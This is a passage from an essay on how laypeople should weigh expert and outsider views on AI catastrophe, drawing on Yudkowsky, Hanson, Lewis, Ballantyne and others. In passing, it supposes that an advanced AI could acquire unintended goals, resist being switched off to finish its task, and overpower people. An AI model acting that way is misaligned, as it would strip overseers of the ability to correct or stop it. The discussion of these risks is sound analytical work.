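This is weak evidence. Some of those critics may have read *Nanosystems* and found real faults in it, and if so, no degree should have persuaded them. A doctorate might also have a reasonable but small effect. If it raised someone's estimate of a strange claim from 5% to 8%, that person would still reject the claim, and an observer would conclude that the degree had made no difference. The first commenter under the essay replied that people can have several objections at once, and that a PhD, or the opinions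 of reviewers who have one, can certainly be relevant. The commenter also advised Yudkowsky to worry more about experts who could build on his work and less about average people, because very little convinces them of anything unusual.

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky lists reasons for disagreement that are hard to communicate or expose. They include intuitions people struggle to put into words, patterns they recognise from experience, and attitudes they pick up from a profession, which "may have good reason" for them. This list makes his earlier equation much less useful. Suppose an AI researcher dismisses warnings of catastrophe because she has a feel for what neural networks cannot do. Someone might refute every argument she offers without addressing her real reason, and her disagreement would still be some evidence. The same is true of Yudkowsky's own confidence, insofar as it rests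 on intuitions he hasn't managed to write down.

### When an outsider may overrule the experts

Neither essay explains how to recognise a subject on which the experts are probably wrong. Yudkowsky took this up in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), starting with financial markets. If a $20 bill seems to have been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours, it is probably fake or stuck down, since one of the thousands of people passing would otherwise have taken it. For the same reason, he defers to the market on the price of Microsoft shares. Anyone who spots a mistake in the price can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price.

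Yudkowsky also asks whether the people who notice a mistake would gain anything by fixing it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explains the idea in *Book Review* (2017). Mistakes can last for years if the people in charge gain nothing by correcting them or cannot tell who has the right information. They can also last if a system has broken in so many places that nobody can repair it alone. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, academic researchers want citations and funders want to save lives, so a project that would save many lives but earn few citations may never get done.

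Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He recalls that before 2015, hardly anyone was working on how to give advanced AI safe goals. He could have inferred that there was no useful work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. But he suggests that people should draw this conclusion only about fields that reward those who find such work. This is a good reply to anyone who treats academics' neglect of a danger as proof that it is imaginary, though poor incentives can explain only the neglect and don't show that the danger is real.

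His best case is one he could test at home. An ordinary light box had not helped his wife's severe winter depression, but spending the winter in sunny Chile had. He could find no published study of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient without a control group proves little about the treatment. Trying it was still clearly sensible, because a mistake would have cost only $600 and he would have found out within months, whereas few of his claims about AI can be checked so quickly and inexpensively.

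### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with Japan's central bank. In a paper about AI and economic growth, Yudkowsky had called Japan's monetary policy "utterly deranged" because the bank was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know. Japan had a shrinking, ageing population and heavy regulation, either of which might explain its slow growth. Yudkowsky answers that he relied on economists' blogs rather than working out the economics himself. He sided with writers such as Scott Sumner, who had made correct predictions before and whose reasoning made sense to him.

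He was willing to believe that a central bank could be so wrong because its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. Alexander illustrates this with an invented points system for a central banker's reputation. A banker who keeps money tight gets 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses, since tight money is the respectable choice. A banker who loosens money also gets 10 points in a boom but loses 10 in a collapse. If the chance of a boom under tight money is 40%, keeping money tight earns 4 points on average. Loosening it earns more only if that raises the chance of a boom above 70%, so a banker who knew that loose money would raise it to 65% would still have a selfish reason to refuse.

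The bank then changed course. Andolfatto (2016) recounts in *the failure to inflate japan* that it announced a 2% inflation target jointly with the government in January 2013, and in April said it would create money to buy securities on a larger scale than normal. According to Yudkowsky, the economy had been shrinking but immediately grew by 2.3%, adjusted for inflation. He treats this as a rare chance to see his advice tested.

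Official statistics do not support that account. Japan's output fell sharply in the global recession of 2008–09, but it was not on a downward trend before 2013. It grew by about 2% that year, with no obvious change in trend afterwards. Japan also saw no sustained rise in inflation before 2022, apart from a jump in 2014 caused by a higher sales tax. A commenter on the book's first chapter also questioned whether the old policy had been such a disaster. Between 1992 and 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan and 2.0% in the United States, and Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

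Sumner believes that the new policy did raise output for a time, citing share prices and falling unemployment, but he considers Yudkowsky's claim that trillions of dollars were at stake excessive. So Yudkowsky probably chose the better side, but he exaggerated the size of the mistake and misreported the growth figures that he thought had proved him right. Readers of the AI debate can easily make a similar error, since someone might rightly trust Hinton that AI is dangerous and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

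The example is also a poor test of whether argument should outweigh authority. As another commenter pointed out, a person who understood none of the economics could have sided with Sumner just because his predictions had been better. Yudkowsky mentions that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank's policy, so he was hardly a lone outsider. He is candid about his mistakes and calls the example cherry-picked. He says that John has a good record of catching his errors and once won money from him by betting that AI, Yudkowsky's own subject, would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected.

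In a later chapter he describes losing another bet, $25 at even odds, that physicists would not discover the Higgs boson. When they did, he decided that he had trusted them too little. For this reason, he recommends betting on everything.

### Choosing between experts

*Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), Hanson's review of the book, lists three ways Yudkowsky says readers can hope to beat the experts. At most a couple of times in their lives, they might add something substantial to human knowledge after years of work. About once a year, they might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them personally. And they can often pick the right side when experts disagree, which is what anyone comparing Hinton with LeCun is trying to do.

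Hanson thinks the book is excellent on broken institutions but largely fails to show that readers can pick sides in expert disputes. People can often do better than official advice by acting directly, for example by ignoring an investment adviser and buying an index fund, but that does not help them decide which of two economists is right. To do this reliably, Hanson argues, readers would have to be better than the experts, not just the public, at noticing when they are probably mistaken. Yudkowsky suggests that knowing probability theory and common biases can give readers this advantage, but Hanson finds no evidence in the book that it does, or that the effect is large enough.

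Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky's confidence comes from believing that he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. Hanson notes that many sides in many disputes believe this about themselves, and that most must be wrong. He allows an exception for people trying to make a major discovery, who may need to assume that they are better than average within their own subject. That exception might excuse Yudkowsky's confidence as a researcher, but it is not a reason for his readers to share it.

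The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more practical complaint in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In the last third of the book, Yudkowsky recounts conversations in which he gave people advice but leaves out what the conversations were about. Aaronson finds that the advice could be good or terrible, depending on the missing details. Readers of those chapters therefore cannot judge the argument and have to take Yudkowsky's word for it.

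### Modesty

Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, goes much further than Hanson. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge, and should almost always believe what the best available experts believe.

He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure that a certain tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knew nothing about trees should say 60%, because over thousands of such disagreements, averaging their estimates would beat always siding with either one. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so he should say 60% too. If he then moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves looks convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since his original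 80% already took them into account.

This directly challenges the 2007 equation. Adam has the whole argument, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning he should learn nothing from Beatrice's opinion. Lewis replies that people who disagree often accept the same considerations and differ only over how much each one matters. Beatrice's 40% is a second estimate of something Adam may have misjudged. Lewis's point seems right for most of the AI debate. Hinton and LeCun both know that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but they weigh it very differently.

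Lewis is especially wary of arguments that seem to settle a question when the experts already know them. A student in an introductory economics class learns that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then finds that 38 leading economists, who all know that argument, were fairly evenly split on whether it does. In the same way, a reader who finds MIRI's case conclusive should ask why LeCun, who has surely heard it, does not, and a reader convinced by Newport's case should ask the same about Bengio.

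Many people explain such disagreement by saying that the experts have bad incentives. Lewis would ask them, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so do amateurs, who know less economics. Most cranks can also explain why the establishment ignores them. Lewis compares even the best contrarians to venture capitalists, because they are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. He offers no count to support this. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept his thesis, so by his own rule he should probably give it up. Lewis admits this and makes an exception for the rule itself.

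A more serious problem is deciding who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. On AI catastrophe, a modest person could defer to machine-learning researchers in general or to the few who study the danger full-time. Relying on the specialists might be a mistake, as Lewis's example of philosophers of religion shows. Most of them believe in God, unlike most other philosophers, probably because believers are more likely to choose the subject. People who already fear AI are also more likely to make a career of studying the danger. Deciding how much to discount their opinion requires the kind of personal judgement that Lewis wanted to avoid.

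If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis therefore suggests that people keep two numbers, one for how the evidence looks to them and another for what they believe after taking other people's views into account. A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory while privately accepting that it is probably wrong. Lewis recommends publishing the first number, so that others do not count the same opinion twice. Suppose Charlie's own estimate for the oak is 40%, like Beatrice's, so that the average of the three is about 53%. If Beatrice instead reports 60%, because she has already adjusted her estimate out of respect for Adam, Charlie will calculate an average of 60% and give Adam's opinion too much weight. People who publish estimates of the risk from AI rarely say which kind of number they are giving, so anyone who averages those estimates may be counting some opinions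 twice.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Scott Alexander's objection to following arguments, in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (reposted in 2019), starts from his experience of reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*. Velikovsky's theory seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for it, until he read the replies to them and changed his mind again. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted each other, so at least some of them had to be wrong.

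Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding one convincing gives him no reason to believe it. This is the bottom row of the table above, where the listener misjudges arguments half the time and only the speaker's expertise matters. He therefore believes the professors and refuses to let any clever outsider change his mind. He thinks most people should do the same most of the time, because otherwise any swindler or politician could talk them into anything.

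But he applies the policy only to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. On other subjects, he still trusts his own reasoning. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments. He thinks they are more likely to fall for pseudoscience or terrorism, but are also the only people who can discover that a basic and widely held belief is wrong.

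Readers can test whether they are able to judge arguments about AI catastrophe by doing on purpose what Alexander did by accident. They could read MIRI's case and then Newport's, and a month later read another pair in the opposite order. If they agree with whichever side they read last each time, their agreement is worthless and they should go back to counting experts. If their opinion stays roughly the same, they can give it some weight, although it could still be wrong. The test is free and doesn't require a degree, but readers have to be willing to admit the result.

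### Status in a community that prizes argument

A community that follows Yudkowsky's advice should judge its own leading writers by their arguments too. Lewis, a sympathetic insider, thought that the rationalist community and the overlapping effective altruism movement did not do this. He writes that members would declare the answer to a famously hard question obvious and say that the experts just needed to understand the Sequences better. He quotes a statement on LessWrong that the site had "fully and completely dissolved" an ancient philosophical problem. He also writes that when specialists looked at the community's supposed breakthroughs, they often found them rudimentary.

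Lewis found the same people very deferential to their own side. He wrote that their agreement with a few "thought leaders" approached "fawning obeisance". As a result, in his view, a community that told its members to think for themselves had gathered around one eccentric and overconfident position. The researcher Ben Garfinkel later made a similar complaint about deference to Yudkowsky in particular. Lewis's description is one member's impression from 2017, and he deliberately left out individual cases. It is still worth taking seriously, because he was criticising members of his own community, whose respect he presumably wanted.

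Yudkowsky attributes much of this criticism to an obsession with status. When people in Europe asked him why MIRI thought it could do better than academia, he answered that donations freed its researchers from the need to chase publications. He felt that his listeners heard only a claim that MIRI deserved more respect than universities. He describes himself as more or less blind to the urge to keep people in their place. His distinction between incentives and prestige is fair, but his own deference seems to follow personal respect quite closely. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky has learned to avoid disagreeing with two associates he greatly respects, but is much less inclined to do the same with everyone else.

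LessWrong handled the Bank of Japan example better than Lewis might have predicted. Members exposed the mistake about Japan's growth themselves, and many readers accepted the correction. One held back a vote for a week in case Yudkowsky or a macroeconomics expert replied, so that others wouldn't rush to follow. But another, who called himself "basically an apologist", defended the example as mostly right. A third treated the mistake as further support for the book, on the grounds that it showed even a mistaken reasoner could beat the experts.

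The voting system can also discourage dissent. One commenter under *Is That Your True Rejection?* predicted losing a lot of points for objecting to a popular reply, then objected anyway. Readers can see who wrote a post before they vote on it, so a high score may partly reflect the writer's reputation. An outsider reading a highly rated post about AI catastrophe should therefore treat the score as a kind of credential.

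## Epistemic trespassing and who is charged with it

People who earn a reputation in one subject often speak about others. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefit. Pauling accused them of fraud, and companies that made vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign against the researchers.

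The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as a leading example in *Epistemic Trespassing*. The phrase means passing judgment on questions in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills. The two sides of the debate about AI catastrophe accuse each other of it. Some people who build AI have said that the alarm comes from outsiders who do not understand the technology, while critics of Hinton say that he learned nothing about economics from building AI.

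### Ballantyne's account

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret the evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

A trespasser can lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. For example, a philosopher might read every paper on how AI systems behave after training but lack the skills to tell a careful experiment from a careless one. A statistician might have those skills but lack the evidence, having never looked at the experiments.

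Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them requires evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what wiped out the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in just one of these who gives a confident answer is trespassing, even if the question looks like an ordinary part of their job.

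Ballantyne argues that once experts recognise that a question is hybridized, they have reason to doubt that their own field's methods are sufficient. He therefore rejects the objection that one good method is enough, as it is for a mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine and can ignore another test that takes hours. He thinks these experts should become less confident unless they have a good defence, and he considers three.

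The first defence is that the other field has nothing useful to add. Ballantyne accepts this about astrology, but he warns that researchers easily dismiss work they do not do themselves, and that recognising a worthless field usually takes some knowledge of it. Another defence is that the expert's own evidence already settles the question. An expert who claims this has to explain why other informed people are still arguing.

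Ballantyne expects trespassers to rely most often on the remaining defence, that their skills carry over. In one experiment he describes, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But skills often fail to carry over, even between similar tasks. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. About three quarters misapplied a familiar skill and gave a number.

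A trespasser rarely has a track record in the new field to show that their skills work there. Ballantyne compares trespassers to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it, and who ought to demonstrate this by sitting down to play. People who know little about a subject also tend to lack the knowledge needed to notice their mistakes, so trespassers often feel sure of themselves.

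Ballantyne thinks people may investigate any question they like, as long as they do not form confident opinions about it too early. They can learn the other field, keep to narrower questions, or make conditional claims. For example, a philosopher could say what would follow if training gave an AI unintended goals, and leave it to others to find out whether it does. Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing, so he recommends that people work with a colleague from the other field who can test their answers. He compares this arrangement to an easement, a legal right to cross somebody else's land.

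### Abusing authority

In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, Joshua DiPaolo (2021) wants an account that also covers trespassers who never admit to themselves that they are trespassing. He argues that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect how vulnerable novices are. On this view, Pauling mainly wronged the patients who trusted a Nobel laureate about cancer. An engineer who lectures his relatives about politics is less worrying, because he isn't using his standing as an engineer to convince them.

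DiPaolo's account makes prizes a special concern in the AI debate, because a listener who hears that Hinton won a Nobel Prize may assume that it shows expertise on the odds of human extinction. Saying "I am not an expert on this" might not correct that impression. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses do not avoid trespassing just by adding such a qualification. Hinton's comment that experts are guessing at the odds is more useful because it qualifies the estimate itself as well as his expertise.

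Keeping quiet can also do harm. If Hinton had refused to discuss anything beyond neural networks, the public would have missed a warning that draws on his long experience studying how these networks learn. DiPaolo's objection is strongest when a speaker's fame makes people trust a claim the speaker has no special ability to judge.

### Neighbouring fields

In *Epistemic neighbors* (2022), Jamie Carlin Watson argues that Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who cross boundaries between fields. Watson, a clinical ethicist, describes an oncologist who recommends a bone marrow transplant for a patient in a hematologist's care. The hematologist knows that the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to qualify for one. She can reject the advice without claiming to be an expert on cancer, because the two doctors share a large body of medical knowledge and she knows more about the patient's overall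 condition.

Watson holds that experts have authority in another field only as far as it overlaps with their own. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the official definition of brain death, which she helps to write into policy, but not about the settings on a ventilator. By the same reasoning, Hinton's knowledge of neural networks should give his views a lot of weight on whether training produces unintended behaviour, less on whether an AI could defeat an army, and very little on whether governments should ban superintelligence.

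Watson also suggests that novices consult a "council of trust", a group of experts from neighbouring fields who are free to disagree with each other. Someone worried by the fraudulent 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism could have asked a researcher from another part of medicine. Long before the journal retracted the paper, that researcher could have explained that it was only one study. Watson admits that councils help much less with new problems, such as a new virus in early 2020, when the relevant experts are unsure or divided. This seriously limits the help a council could give on AI catastrophe, because such a catastrophe would be new by definition and experts in closely related fields, such as Hinton and LeCun, already disagree about it.

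### Knowing whom to trust

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that trespassers have the relevant evidence and skills more often than most philosophers recognise. But they think a justified trespasser must also know how to defer and to whom. Deferring, in their sense, means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously, and being suitably cautious about dissent. Knowing how to do this is mostly practical knowledge that comes from long experience in a field, so outsiders almost always lack it. A newcomer might build an argument on an impressive paper without knowing that specialists stopped trusting its method years ago.

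This condition explains how a clever person can read widely and still be badly wrong, but it is harder to apply to a young subject. Yudkowsky was already writing about which goals to give an advanced AI in 2004, whereas Bengio made AI's risks his main work only in 2023. Yudkowsky may therefore know better which arguments about AI's goals people have already tried and abandoned, while Bengio has a far better sense of which machine learning results to believe. Long experience can also teach people to share a field's mistakes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody's caution comes from wisdom or habit.

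### Can a writer with no degree trespass?

Ballantyne writes about experts who leave their own field, and explicitly sets aside people with no special expertise. Under his definition, Yudkowsky can trespass only if he is an expert on something. He could be, because Ballantyne requires an expert to have evidence and skills but not a degree, and allows a field to be a very narrow set of questions. One reader might consider Yudkowsky an expert on arguments about AI risk who trespasses when he writes about consciousness. Another might think he has no expertise at all, in which case he would not be trespassing in Ballantyne's sense.

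Watson uses a different word, kibitzers, for people whom nobody recognises as highly competent in any field, after the spectators at a chess match who have an opinion on every move but have never faced the stress of a tournament. Levy and Varley define a trespasser as anyone who lacks expertise in a subject but gives an opinion on it based on their own assessment of the evidence. This clearly covers a self-taught writer who lacks expertise, as well as a reader who compares MIRI's case with Newport's and says which is stronger. Levy thinks that even a novice who uses Goldman's tests to choose between experts is doing something similar to trespassing. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, also use the idea broadly, for people who replace informed opinion with their own incomplete knowledge.

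Whether a writer with no degree can be a trespasser depends on the definition, and settling the definition would not make anyone's claims about AI more or less likely to be true. DiPaolo's concern about vulnerable novices applies either way, because many readers trust Yudkowsky on subjects they cannot check, even though he has no academic authority to abuse.

### The fields behind the argument

The table lists the fields relevant to each step of the argument for AI catastrophe and what each kind of speaker typically lacks. Individuals may know more than is typical of their kind. For example, Hinton has training in psychology and Bostrom has training in neuroscience.

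| Step | Fields that bear on it | A machine-learning professor usually lacks | A philosopher usually lacks | A self-taught writer usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses people in general | Machine learning, neuroscience, economics of research | Economics of research | Experience of building AI systems | Experience of building AI systems |
| 2. Training gives it unintended goals | Machine learning, AI safety, decision theory | Decision theory and often the AI safety literature | Skill in running and judging experiments | Skill in running and judging experiments |
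| 3. It could overpower people | Computer security, biology, military strategy, politics | Nearly all of these, except perhaps some computer security | All of these | All of these |
| 4. This is likely within some period | Forecasting, machine learning, economics | Practice in forecasting, economics | Practice in forecasting, direct knowledge of AI research | Direct knowledge of AI research, economics |
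| 5. Preventing it deserves priority | Ethics, economics, public policy | All of these | Economics and public policy | Formal training in any of these |

A self-taught writer may have filled some of these gaps by reading, but listeners can't rely on an examiner to confirm it. Philosophers and engineers also tend to think about AI differently. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes a distinction by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People with an engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. People with a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that are implausible with today's technology. It is easy to miss unprecedented dangers with the engineering approach and to invent them with the philosophical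 one.

Knowing one or two fields well leaves a surprising amount of uncertainty. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that the first three steps are true, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are. The chance that all three hold is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher somehow knows that p₁ is 80% and p₂ is 50%. She knows little about security, biology or politics, so she can say only that p₃ is between 5% and 90%. Her estimate for all three steps together then ranges from 2% to 36%. The highest value is still 18 times the lowest, as it was for p₃ alone, even though she knows her own field perfectly.

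Sceptics have an easier task than people who warn of catastrophe, because they can dismiss this argument by showing that just one of its steps is very unlikely. If a researcher could show that p₂ is at most 1%, the whole argument would have at most a 1% chance of being right, however easily an AI could defeat an army. LeCun could therefore use Ballantyne's second defence and say that evidence from his own field is enough. But he would have to explain why Hinton and Bengio, who know the same field equally well, don't find that evidence conclusive.

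Lacking a specialism also matters more in some fields than in others. In *Too humble for words*, Levy writes that expert judgement is reliable where events quickly and clearly expose wrong predictions and people can isolate causes. Machine learning meets these conditions fairly well for existing systems, since a researcher who expects a model to pass a test can run the test. Nobody has watched a superhuman AI try to take over the world, so no specialist has been able to check predictions about step three as a whole in this way. Specialists still know much more than other people about parts of it, such as how hard it is to break into a power grid.

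### Charges against outsiders

In November 2014, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* that the alarm about AI was coming from prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". He told readers to relax, because he thought these people misunderstood both the real progress in AI and how far away machines with intentions of their own were.

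Brooks repeated the charge in a 2017 interview with TechCrunch, which the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) quotes. Asked about Elon Musk's warnings, Brooks named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as others who called AI an existential threat, and said that all these people "don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product.

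His description fitted the people he named, but it no longer fits everyone who warns of catastrophe, since Hinton and Bengio have worked in AI for decades. His point about practical difficulty is still good evidence against expecting a laboratory demonstration to change the world within months. It is much weaker evidence about what AI will eventually be able to do. An aircraft engineer in 1910 knew how often engines failed, but he could not have judged from that experience whether people could reach the Moon.

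LeCun has been even more dismissive. A news article reposted by the AI Now Institute quotes him, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He was attacking the idea, not the qualifications of the people who hold it. He could hardly say that only outsiders believed it once the two people who shared the Turing Award with him had started issuing warnings.

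### Yudkowsky on consciousness

Academic philosophers have a more specific complaint about Yudkowsky, concerning philosophical zombies. These are imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts.

In his essay *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky treated the zombie argument as a case for epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effect on anything. He objected that people talk about their own consciousness, and if consciousness had no effects, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that what they say is accurate. He assured readers that he was not attacking a straw man and referred them to an encyclopedia entry on zombies.

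David Chalmers, one of the best-known defenders of the zombie argument, replied in a comment under the essay. He accepts that zombies are logically possible but does not endorse epiphenomenalism. As he sees it, the argument leaves three options: consciousness might affect the physical world from outside it, have no effects, or be part of the underlying nature of matter. Even if Yudkowsky had refuted the second, the other two would remain. According to the encyclopedia entry, too, believers in zombies did not seem to have to be epiphenomenalists.

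*Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, an August 2023 essay by a philosophy undergraduate, uses this mistake to argue that people should stop deferring to Yudkowsky. The student had been a devoted reader and once built a school debating case around Yudkowsky's favourite interpretation of quantum physics. He later noticed that Yudkowsky sounded persuasive on subjects the student knew nothing about, but was nearly always unreasonable on those he did know. He inferred that Yudkowsky was probably unreliable on the unfamiliar subjects too.

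Yudkowsky did make a mistake about zombies, and he made it worse by insisting he had described his opponents fairly. But the mistake is subtle, since some philosophers think the possibility of zombies does lead to epiphenomenalism, given further plausible assumptions. It also has no direct bearing on AI catastrophe, because an AI would not need to be conscious to overpower people. It matters mainly as evidence that Yudkowsky can be very confident about a literature he has misunderstood.

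The undergraduate's inference is reasonable, but he could test Yudkowsky only on the few subjects he knew. On AI, he relies on Jacob Cannell, a critic he quotes as saying that Yudkowsky misunderstands the physical limits on how efficiently a brain can compute. The undergraduate admits that he does not know what the limit in question is, but he trusts Cannell because Cannell "seems to know what he's talking about". He regrets having placed much the same kind of trust in Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that the essay reported somebody's claim to authority without showing any error. He added that the brain cannot be close to the limit, because nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions back into place after each signal.

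In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, Scott Alexander defends Yudkowsky against a similar list of complaints. On quantum physics, he notes that Yudkowsky is no more confident in the many-worlds interpretation than some experts are, including the Oxford physicist David Deutsch. This shows that the position is not a crank's, but Yudkowsky may still not have been entitled to Deutsch's confidence, since other leading physicists disagree with Deutsch and a self-taught reader is less able than a physicist to judge who is right.

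### Yudkowsky on decision theory

A dispute about decision theory bears more directly on AI. Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising a single, consistent measure of value. Part of his argument is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could give up money and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome with $100 to the same trip without it, but has no preference between a trip to Oslo and either of these. It might swap Rome with the money for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the money, leaving it $100 worse off.

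Critics answer that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up Rome with $100, it would refuse Rome without the money and go to Oslo. It would lose nothing, and its preferences could remain incomplete.

Yudkowsky's defenders say that an agent with this rule looks from the outside as if its preferences had no gaps. The critics reply that almost any behaviour can look consistent if it is interpreted generously enough. Someone who pays $1 to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, $1 to swap strawberry for chocolate and $1 to get the vanilla back might simply value that exact sequence of events. A theory that allows this explanation can't predict anything, because it is compatible with any behaviour. The critics seem right about this, but they have removed only one argument for step two. Even an AI whose preferences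 had gaps could resist being switched off because staying on would help it finish its task.

Yudkowsky and Soares also developed functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's accurate predictions of it. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay. Under the theory, a person should refuse to pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Critics object that someone who has already been threatened might do better to pay.

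The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on this theory for a journal and found serious faults, but was willing to reconsider it after heavy revision. Soares later defended the theory with Ben Levinstein, a philosophy professor, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. This is close to the collaboration that Ballantyne recommends. Publication shows that specialists consider the theory worth discussing, though it doesn't prove the theory correct. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that its inventors simply do not understand the subject.

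### Charges against professors and executives

In April 2026, LeCun accused leaders of his own profession of speaking about things they did not understand. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs. According to Business Today (2026), LeCun responded that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. He told people to listen to economists on this subject, not to Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself.

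LeCun added in a post on X that he loves Hinton, but that Hinton "understands even less than Dario" about the subject. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* reports that LeCun compared what a technology executive knows about labour economics to what the head of a Formula 1 team knows about thermodynamics. In May, he told the news site Axios that chief executives have an interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. Fortune (2026) reports that he called their gloomy predictions about jobs "extremely destructive".

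LeCun's charge is more persuasive because he applies it to himself. It is about jobs, not extinction, but the same reasoning applies to several steps of the argument for AI catastrophe. For example, a career in neural networks does not teach anyone how an army would respond to a rogue AI. However, LeCun does not always follow his own advice. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction, which by his own standard is a question for psychologists.

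LeCun's advice to ask economists also has a problem, because economists disagree. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment sorts people in the debate about AI and jobs into three camps. It puts David Autor among "the excited" and Daron Acemoglu among "the patient", though both were on LeCun's list of economists to listen to. It puts a third economist, Anton Korinek, among "the alarmed", with Amodei and Altman.

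The camps disagree about when AI will reliably do many work tasks and how quickly new jobs will appear. AI researchers know more about the first question and economists about the second. The future of jobs is therefore a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense, and leaving it entirely to economists would also be a mistake. Even if Amodei knows nothing about past technological revolutions, he may still have useful evidence about what next year's AI will be able to do.

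Critics also doubt professors' ability to forecast. Grace and colleagues warned that AI researchers may not be skilled at forecasting, and critics often cite Hinton's old prediction about radiologists. Economists and philosophers aren't automatically skilled at it either, so the objection is a reason to distrust almost everyone's predicted dates.

The charge of trespassing is weaker on ethical questions. Machine-learning professors have no special insight into how to weigh a small risk of extinction against medical discoveries that faster AI might bring, but that choice isn't reserved for any profession. A person doesn't need a degree in moral philosophy to object to a risk of being killed, and Hinton is as entitled to an opinion as anyone else. He would be trespassing only if he presented his preference as a finding of computer science.

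### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, argues that even AI researchers are often outsiders to AI safety. Most specialize in a branch of AI such as computer vision. In a passage Field quotes, he writes that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

Field tested this idea with a survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his study.

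He asked how well people knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival. This idea is central to many arguments that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile.

Field writes in his summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. By comparison, nobody was unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a more specialised tool.

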